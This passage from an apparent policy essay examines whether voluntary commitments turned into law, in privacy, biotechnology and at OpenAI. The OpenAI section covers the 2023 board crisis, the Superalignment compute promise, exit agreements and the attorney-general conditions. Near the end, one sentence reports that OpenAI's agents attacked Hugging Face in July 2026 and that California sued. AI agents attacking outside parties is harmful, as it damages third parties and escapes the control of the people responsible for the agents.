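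US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the FTC could take action against a site that broke its own posted privacy policy, though a site could avoid this risk by promising little. In 1998 the FTC brought such a case against GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages, for misrepresenting how it used their information.

The United States still has no general federal privacy law. It has separate laws for children's data, medical records, financial information and a few other subjects, and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive conduct covers some of the rest. The most promising recent bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached a full House vote. Around twenty states have passed general privacy laws.

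### Do Not Track

Do Not Track, a later attempt at self-regulation, was supposed to let people refuse online tracking with a single browser setting. When it was switched on, the browser sent every website a request not to track the user. The request had no effect unless websites and advertisers chose to respect it.

FTC staff endorsed the idea in December 2010, and the main browsers soon adopted it. In February 2012, at a White House event, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the main advertising trade groups, promised that its members would honour a browser signal. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, was meanwhile trying to settle what the signal required, but its members could not agree on what counted as tracking. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data as long as they did not use it to target adverts, while privacy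 advocates wanted the collection to stop.

Then Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. The advertisers replied that a default was not a user's choice and that they would not honour it. They had a point, since their promise concerned people who had asked not to be tracked, but their refusal also showed that they could afford to keep the promise only while few people used the signal. The alliance left the working group in September 2013, Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and the consortium closed the group in January 2019 because so few companies had adopted the standard.

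No federal law followed. Senator Jay Rockefeller had introduced Do Not Track bills in 2011 and 2013, but neither came to a vote. Nobody had compliance figures comparable to the German removal rates, and nobody could have produced them without an agreed definition of tracking. The idea succeeded only after California legally required businesses to treat a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid the state $1.2 million to settle a case brought partly because it had ignored the signal.

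### Two scandals that met a bill

Like Dodd-Frank, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was a stalled bill that a scandal revived. Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, had proposed it in January 2012 to replace a 1995 privacy directive. By June 2013 it was held up by more than 3,000 amendments. Prospect reports that Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the bill, complained to Le Monde on 2 June that most of them came from outside the EU. Four days later, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents, which showed that the US National Security Agency had access to data held by large American technology companies.

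Reding presented the GDPR as Europe's answer, and in March 2014 the Parliament approved its version with only ten votes against. The leaks affected the text as well as the timing. An early draft limited when companies could hand Europeans' data to foreign authorities, but the Commission removed that clause before publication, after American lobbying. The Parliament restored it after the leaks, and a weaker version remains in the final law. The clause's return is better evidence of the leaks' influence than the order of events alone, because the clause dealt with what Snowden had exposed.

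The process was still slow after the leaks. National governments took until June 2015 to agree on their position, and the law applied only from May 2018. Europe would probably have replaced its ageing directive eventually without the leaks, though perhaps with something weaker. The GDPR also did little about the scandal itself, because it regulates companies and does not cover national security agencies.

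California's privacy law began with a private citizen, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart, who started work on a ballot measure in 2017, months before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. Facebook was helping to pay for the campaign against the measure when the scandal broke, but withdrew its support in April, the week its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress. Mactaggart's campaign collected about 629,000 signatures, far more than it needed.

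Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day he could withdraw it. The legislature wrote a bill in about a week and passed it unanimously on the deadline. Companies disliked the bill but feared the ballot measure more, because later legislatures would have found it much harder to amend. The law cites Cambridge Analytica's misuse of personal data as one of its reasons. The scandal had weakened the opposition, but the rules on ballot measures set the deadline.

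Congress heard about the same scandal from the same witness and passed no privacy law. It had no comparable deadline, and the FTC could act without such a law. Facebook had accepted a binding FTC order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Culpepper and colleagues count California's law and the Digital Services Act as evidence that some governments have taken on the technology companies since Cambridge Analytica. The scandal's connection to California's law is fairly direct, while the case for its connection to the EU's act rests mostly on timing.

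### Why the German deadline held

Germany had a deadline, an official test, a minister who had promised a law, and a draft ready when the results came out. The United States had several of these in 2000 but still did not legislate. The FTC had set a deadline and run official surveys, and senators had already introduced privacy bills.

| Case | Deadline | Official test | Who pressed for a law | Result |
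|---|---|---|---|---|
| German hate speech promise | March 2017 | Removal of reported posts | A minister whose coalition controlled parliament | Law in 2017 |
| EU disinformation code | None for a law | Staff assessment, using companies' data | The Commission, which can propose laws | New code in 2022, tied to a law |
| US website privacy | End of 1998, then dropped | Surveys of websites | An agency that could only ask Congress | A law for children only |
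| Do Not Track | None that held | None | A senator without enough support | No federal law |
| California privacy | 28 June 2018 | None | A campaigner with a ballot measure | Law in 2018 |

The FTC lacked the power to carry out its threat. Pitofsky could only send Congress a recommendation, on which his own commissioners were divided, and the next president replaced him. Maas, by contrast, belonged to a coalition with about four fifths of the seats in the Bundestag, so companies had good reason to believe him, and the September 2017 election gave the coalition a reason to finish before the summer. Mactaggart held no office, but he could put his measure to the voters if the legislature did nothing.

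The subject also made legislation easier in Germany, where the posts were already crimes and parliament had only to decide who should remove them and how fast. American legislators would first have had to decide what websites owed their visitors, and the EU could not order platforms to delete statements that were merely false. Most AI safety commitments are closer to the American case, because no existing law defines how dangerous a model may be.

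These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and in Germany the conditions were not independent. The same minister, Maas, set the deadline, helped pay for the test and had the draft law written. A government that already wants a law will tend to arrange all three, and the failed promise may then serve mainly to justify a decision it was inclined to make. Even so, the companies could have passed the test, as YouTube showed, and that could have embarrassed Maas.

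## Biotechnology: research rules enforced through funding, and what violations changed

In the 1970s, American biologists turned a voluntary promise into rules with penalties. This worked without a law from Congress because most of them depended on government grants. Researchers later broke the rules several times, once in a trial that killed a patient. These cases show what a violation can change when someone already has the power to punish it.

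### A moratorium that became a condition of grants

In 1973, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some of them feared that this "recombinant DNA" could create a dangerous germ. In July 1974, a committee chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. Berg had already dropped a recombinant DNA experiment because colleagues were worried. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that work could resume with precautions matched to the suspected danger of each experiment.

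Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known violation of the moratorium while it was purely voluntary. But it lasted less than a year, and many of the people it restrained had helped design it.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar conclusions as interim rules and issued full guidelines in June 1976. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, explains that the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then imposed them on their own grantees. Private companies were not bound by them, though most chose to comply.

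The first known violation came within a year. In January 1977, NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, pending certification by NIH's director. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco heard about the approval by phone. One of them, Axel Ullrich, was racing other laboratories to copy the rat insulin gene and started using the plasmid before it was certified. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich learned on 4 February that it was not certified but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after the head of the laboratory had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. Ullrich then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. In May the university announced its success without mentioning the first attempt.

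The journal *Science* revealed the violation on 30 September. NIH investigated but took no further action. By then it had certified the original plasmid, which turned out to be safer than the alternatives.

NIH was harder on Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had openly called the dangers imaginary. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for Thomas's experiments. NIH froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months, then concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules. A funder can act quickly because it does not have to prove a violation first, but it can therefore punish an innocent researcher.

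### Why Congress passed no law

In March 1977, two bills to regulate the research were before Congress, and people in Washington considered a law inevitable. Fourteen more bills followed. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The main Senate and House bills both passed committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

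Cook-Deegan gives several reasons. NIH's committee had started work and added members who were not scientists. Experts increasingly thought that the danger of an accident was low, and the first copied genes showed what the technique could do for medicine. Scientists also lobbied hard. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported at the time that some of those who had first raised the alarm were now trying to stop the strictest provisions. Harlyn Halvorson, who led the campaign, complained that Kennedy's bill would "delegate too much authority to lay people" (quoted in Fields, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*).

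Supporters of a federal law also disagreed about local control. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had obtained a pause in some experiments at Harvard and MIT, and in February 1977 it passed its own safety ordinance. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* reported that Harvard and other universities therefore wanted federal law to override local rules, while environmental groups wanted to keep local control. *Red Tape and DNA*, also in the Crimson, reported that Harvard withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment softened it.

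The San Francisco violation became public while these bills were still pending, and the Senate held a hearing on it that November, but the bills did not pass. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to a stricter law if it had come out in the spring, when Congress was most worried. The laboratory's silence may therefore have affected the outcome more than the violation did. But Cook-Deegan allows that prompt disclosure of an honest mistake might have increased confidence in NIH's system.

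The guidelines were probably easier to correct than a law would have been. By 1981 NIH had exempted most experiments with the strain of bacteria that about 80% of studies used. Cook-Deegan calls heavy regulation, in retrospect, "a serious error". This judgement depends on the danger having turned out to be small, which nobody could be sure of in 1977. If the danger had been large, the gap for privately funded work would have looked much worse.

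### The punishment of Martin Cline

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried gene therapy on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's committee for protecting human subjects had spent about a year considering a similar proposal, and all four outside experts it consulted thought the experiment was premature. The committee rejected the proposal the day after Cline's last treatment in Italy. Cline had also used recombinant DNA after promising the Israeli hospital that he would not.

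The *Los Angeles Times* first reported the story in October. Cline resigned as department head, and NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). NIH also required advance approval for any further work he did on human subjects or recombinant DNA, and sent its report on him to the reviewers of his future applications. Cline argued that UCLA's review had been slow and inexpert. The board upheld the penalty because flaws in the review process did not excuse ignoring it.

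This enforcement strengthened the scheme. While the Cline case was under way, two scientists proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The case also led NIH to have the committee review gene therapy trials before they began, and the committee had considered 149 of them by the end of 1996.

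The main bills had failed two years before Cline was punished, however, so his punishment can't explain why biologists avoided a law. The existence of the guidelines is a more likely explanation. Cook-Deegan considers faith in scientists' self-regulation "arguably the most important factor" in weakening demand for legislation. If so, the guidelines helped forestall a law, though their effect is hard to separate from that of declining fear of the research itself.

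### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers infused a modified virus carrying a working gene into his liver. He died four days later. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes Gelsinger's death as the first directly attributed to gene transfer.

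Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, found that Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly on the day he was treated for him to qualify. Earlier participants had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the trial's rules required a halt, but the researchers continued and did not promptly tell the FDA about the reactions. They also did not tell participants that monkeys had died after much higher doses. James Wilson, who led the institute running the trial, held shares in a company with rights to his discoveries. He denied that money had influenced any clinical decision, and the university maintained that nobody could have foreseen Gelsinger's death.

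NIH then asked gene therapy researchers across the country for their safety data. They sent in 691 reports of serious adverse events, which include deaths and severe illnesses, 652 of which NIH had never seen, according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*. Many participants were already gravely ill, so the treatment may not have caused most of these events. But researchers had to report every serious event immediately, whatever its cause, so that NIH could look for patterns. Officials told a Senate hearing in February 2000 that they had "no explanation" for the missing reports, according to California Healthline. They said staff shortages had led them to rely on researchers' written reports instead of inspections.

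NIH had also weakened its own oversight in 1997, when its advisory committee lost the power to approve or reject new kinds of gene therapy trial. After that, the committee could only discuss them, and researchers could enrol patients before it had done so. Some of the people consulted for NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) said the change had sent researchers the message that the committee's recommendations were unimportant.

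Officials added several duties:

- **March 2000.** Companies and institutions running gene therapy trials had to send the FDA their plans for monitoring them, as HHS (2000), the federal health department, announced.
- **May 2000.** Training in research ethics became a condition of NIH grants for clinical research, according to a second announcement by HHS (2000).
- **October 2000.** NIH barred researchers from enrolling patients until its committee had finished its review.
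- **November 2001.** NIH set deadlines for reporting unexpected serious events that the treatment might have caused: seven days if they were fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days otherwise. It also created a board to look for patterns across trials.

The last of these was narrower than the rule it replaced, because other serious events could now be reported annually. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2001) explains that NIH aimed to match the FDA's rules so that more researchers would comply. Two trade associations and four companies objected, partly because they feared that NIH would publish commercial secrets.

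The committee had already begun discussing the secrecy of safety reports in September 1999, so NIH might have clarified that part of its rules anyway. But it is hard to see what else would have made NIH look for 652 missing reports. Gelsinger's death therefore seems to have caused most of these changes, and the requirement to finish the review before enrolment was a clear improvement. In Gelsinger and Shamoo (2008), *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?*, Gelsinger's father and a co-author still called proactive oversight "extremely limited". In 2019 NIH stopped accepting gene therapy plans and safety reports, leaving oversight to the FDA and local committees, according to NIH (2019).

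HHS had also wanted Congress to let the FDA fine researchers up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million. The government eventually used an older law against making false claims to obtain federal money, so even after a death, its case rested partly on having paid for the research. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania agreed to pay $517,496 and a partner hospital $514,622, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with patients until 2010. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

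### Gene-edited babies and a new crime in China

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, an international summit organised by the American, British and Chinese academies had declared, in a non-binding statement, that starting such a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines prohibited implanting genetically modified embryos (Library of Congress, 2018), but violating them was not a crime.

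A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published one commentary that called it "ridiculous" to reduce the scandal to this offence, and another that asked how the law would have dealt with He and his team if they had been medical providers.

China changed its rules in stages. On 26 February 2019, three months after the announcement, the health ministry published draft regulations that would require its approval for editing any cells that would end up in a human being, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *China tightens gene-editing regulations in wake of CRISPR baby scandal* (2019). The government issued a final version only in September 2025, to take effect in May 2026. A new civil code, in force since January 2021, forbids research on human genes and embryos that endangers health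 or violates ethics. China also amended its criminal law on 26 December 2020, effective 1 March 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China* (2020). People who illegally implant edited or cloned embryos now face up to seven years in prison.

The civil code is the best evidence that the scandal caused these changes. China had been revising the code since 2002, but added the clause on genes at the last minute because of the uproar over He, according to Technology Networks' *China Set to Tighten Regulations on the Application of Gene Editing*. The criminal provision also closely matches the failure, since it punishes what He did whether or not the offender has a medical licence.

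Nothing comparable happened internationally. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies, but even they proposed that each country commit voluntarily, and no binding worldwide moratorium followed. Countries had regulated the subject differently for decades. By 1997, according to Cook-Deegan, Germany had made such editing a crime, Britain controlled embryo research through a licensing authority, and NIH's committee declined to consider proposals. China needed no other country's agreement, and its own guidelines already defined what was prohibited.

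### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are more like AI companies than university biologists are, because they compete for customers and do not depend on grants. In the 2000s, some of them began checking who their customers were and whether an order matched the DNA of a dangerous germ. Several formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure. In October 2010, the US government published guidance that recommended both checks but did not require them.

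Journalists and researchers have since exposed gaps in the screening. Some companies never joined the scheme, and because screening costs money, companies that screen carefully can lose business to those that don't. For more than a decade, these discoveries led to little beyond revised guidance.

In April 2024, the White House science office issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that declared that they screened their orders. The framework carried out part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so its immediate cause was concern about what AI might help people make, rather than a particular screening failure. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to provide for enforcement, but the office missed that deadline. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy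 Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require the companies themselves to screen orders, whoever their customers are.

### What AI companies do not depend on

NIH could punish Cline because he needed its money for his next experiment. The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want new models sooner. A government could copy the 2024 framework for DNA purchases and let agencies and grantees buy AI only from companies that keep their safety commitments. This would put some pressure on AI companies, but less than on DNA makers, for whom federally funded laboratories are important customers, because most people who pay for AI have no federal grant to lose.

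Biologists also work in institutions that need permission to operate. UCLA had to assure the government in writing that its staff would follow the rules on human subjects, and its own committee could refuse an experiment. An American AI company needs no licence to train a model, and it can usually overrule or dissolve its internal safety board, if it has one.

The third difference is pressure from the profession. Cline's colleagues reviewed his grant applications, so their disapproval could end his experiments. After He's announcement, 122 Chinese scientists condemned the work, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. This pressure has limits even in biology. Several foreign scientists had known of He's plans, and some had advised him against them, but none stopped him or warned the public. The pressure is weaker in AI, where a company that drops a safety promise does not need its critics'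 approval to get funding or release a model. The company as a whole also makes the decision, so there may be no single researcher to shun.

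## The OpenAI board crisis and the rules that followed

Managers at most AI companies can overrule or dissolve an internal safety board. OpenAI tried to avoid this weakness by giving its board the power to dismiss the managers. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later it agreed to take him back.

### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and promised that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person, would benefit all of humanity. By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control, and the mission was supposed to come before those returns, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志) based on Karen Hao's book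 *Empire of AI*. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion more in 2023, but got no seat on the board.

OpenAI's directors owed their legal duties to its mission, and investors could not vote them out. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist investor pressure (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But she said the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

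Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that Microsoft had deployed an early ChatGPT model in India before finishing a mandatory safety check. Altman had briefed OpenAI's board for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting. Zvi quotes this account in *OpenAI #16*.

No law required OpenAI to adopt this structure, so it was a voluntary commitment. But once OpenAI was a charity, the law bound it to its stated purpose, and state attorneys general could enforce that.

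### Four days in November 2023

The board's six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside OpenAI: McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo.

1. **Friday 17 November.** Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chairman. Sutskever told Altman on a video call. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.
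2. **The weekend.** Staff and investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision. Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.
3. **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. According to China Entrepreneur, Murati signed first, although she had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management. Sutskever signed too.
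4. **Tuesday 21 November.** The board agreed to Altman's return. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### Why the legal power was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees work for his successor. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made their threat to leave credible. Without it, 700 people would have had to look for jobs separately. Microsoft could employ them together, supply the computing power, and let them keep using OpenAI's technology, to which it already had rights. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of some of their shares to investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was now in doubt.

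A board that put its mission first could in principle have let the company collapse. Employees complained in their letter that the directors had told managers this might be consistent with the mission. But after Microsoft offered to hire the staff, a collapse would have done little for the mission, because the same people would have built the same systems at a company with no nonprofit in charge.

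Nadella's role is disputed. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* describes him as instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Nadella testified that hiring Altman and the staff was a contingency plan and denied demanding that OpenAI take Altman back.

The board made its position worse by not explaining itself. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and had collected roughly seventy pages of internal messages about Altman and Brockman. Farrow and Marantz found many alleged deceptions in the documents that might each look minor, but no single damning item. Such a case is hard to explain in a press release, and some of the evidence came from people who still worked at OpenAI. McCauley testified that the directors meanwhile heard reports that Altman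 and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "there's been an evil coup".

The German justice ministry published its figures on hate speech along with its draft law, so the companies had to respond to them. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, gave the staff no evidence to weigh against Altman's account. If employees had known that weekend what Murati had told the board, fewer of them might have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, though the money at stake and Microsoft's offer of jobs would still have been strong reasons to sign.

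The new board hired a law firm to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz they were shocked that OpenAI did not release a report.

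### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the chips and machine time used to train and run models. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

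Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to 20%. About six people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Five of them said the problem got worse after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model".

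Unlike the White House commitments, this promise included a number, but it came with no clear method for calculating it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told the New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. Even that figure does not settle whether OpenAI kept the promise, because the promise referred to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If that was 100 units and the total then doubled to 200, 2% of the new total would be 4 units, not far below the 5 units a year required under the 5%-a-year reading.

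But OpenAI does not seem to have made this defense inside the company. The New Yorker reported that when Leike complained, Murati replied that the commitment had never been realistic. If so, OpenAI had made a promise it did not expect to keep. It still gained from the pledge, which Leike called "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept its better chips for work that made money.

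### Exit agreements that kept former staff quiet

The same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that this clause existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees, this equity was most of their wealth.

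Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was correcting its paperwork, and he invited worried former employees to contact him. Within days the company began releasing former staff from the clause.

OpenAI had not promised to avoid such agreements, so they were not a breach, but they made breaches harder to discover. Some of the people who told Kahn about the missing compute insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their equity. A company that can punish people for talking is less likely to be caught breaking its other promises, so it risks less by breaking them.

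### The former directors go to Congress

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, because the profit motive would override internal controls. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, citing the law firm's conclusions.

Toner made the same case to a Senate subcommittee that September. She said her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line" (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). William Saunders, who had left OpenAI after the company cut back his team, told the senators that AI companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing.

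There is little sign that this testimony influenced Congress, which has passed no law on advanced AI since. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, was sympathetic, but he had already proposed licensing advanced AI in September 2023, two months before the crisis. The testimony did not deter investors either. A few weeks after the hearing, they invested another $6.6 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion.

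### The right to warn and California's whistleblower rules

The exit agreements had a clearer effect, because they led to a specific demand. On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four things:

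- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

The letter asked only for new promises. California turned part of it into law in September 2025 with SB 53, its law on advanced AI. OpenAI had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The whistleblower section bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, and from punishing them for reporting one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, but does not have to show that the company broke a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting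 channel and regularly tell their directors what employees report through it.

This idea predates Vox's report on the exit agreements, although it looks like a direct response to them. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, in February 2024, three months before the report. That bill already forbade developers to use employment terms to stop staff from reporting to the authorities, though its early text mainly concerned violations of the bill itself. The protection for people who report a danger that breaks no law is closer to what the letter asked for, and is the part the letter is most likely to have influenced.

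The scandal probably also helped the whistleblower protections survive the veto. When Wiener tried again with SB 53 in early 2025, the bill consisted of those protections and a plan for a public computing centre. He added the duties on safety frameworks months later. Although California did not get the idea for the protections from OpenAI's exit agreements, the agreements made them harder to oppose, because opponents would by then have had to defend something like those old contracts, which Altman himself had disowned.

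The section improves on the companies' promises because employees can sue under it, but it covers less than the letter asked for. It protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may not be protected. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist, as Kahn's sources did.

### Conditions from two attorneys general

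The strongest outside rules came from charity law. In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a company that the nonprofit no longer controlled. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Jennings responded to the plan by opening a review on 9 October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in that state, was already investigating.

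A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called their arguments "serious misconceptions". But that May OpenAI gave up the plan to end the nonprofit's control, after what Jennings described as engagement and prompting by both offices. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, on conditions. The main ones, in Delaware's announcement and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), were:

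- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not serve on the company's board.
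- OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission.

Much of OpenAI's agreement with California made existing arrangements binding. It mostly preserved the authority that OpenAI's board had given the safety committee in September 2024. OpenAI must now warn the attorney general before changing the committee's powers, so it can no longer weaken the arrangement quietly. The agreement can end only if both parties consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it.

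The board crisis was at most an indirect cause of these conditions. Jennings was responding to the restructuring, and she would have had the same powers and much the same reason to use them if the board had never dismissed Altman. The crisis may have encouraged the restructuring by showing investors that a board with no duty to them could suddenly endanger their money. In the October 2024 funding round, investors reportedly obtained the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. This explanation is plausible, but the company's need for capital might have led to the same plan without the crisis.

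The conditions also do little to address what went wrong in 2023. The board then had the legal but not the practical power to dismiss the chief executive, and a 21-day notice period does not stop staff from leaving for a rival. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Altman's dismissal, which lasted four days, comes closest to a counterexample.

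*OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company one year later, found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement for board membership but not its intent. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the required second seat about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on the company's board too, so nearly all the people who are supposed to supervise the company also run it.

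The agreement also did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. California sued over the attack that November under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The agreement had given Bonta's office regular meetings with OpenAI's managers, yet in the complaint the state accuses the company of refusing to provide details of similar incidents.

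### What the 2026 trial added

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its charitable mission. The trial in Oakland in spring 2026 produced sworn evidence about the board's reasons for firing Altman, but it came more than two years too late to help the directors.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She was also concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling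 us". Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, said a nonprofit's board could not accept releasing a model without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts they described.

On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims on that ground, according to Fortune (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promise, or how far a company can move from one. Evidence from the trial drew attention to Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that a committee of the House of Representatives opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys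 general wrote to the securities regulator. Those inquiries concern conflicts of interest, which existing law covers, and not the control of dangerous models.

### Whether the crisis discredited boards or self-regulation

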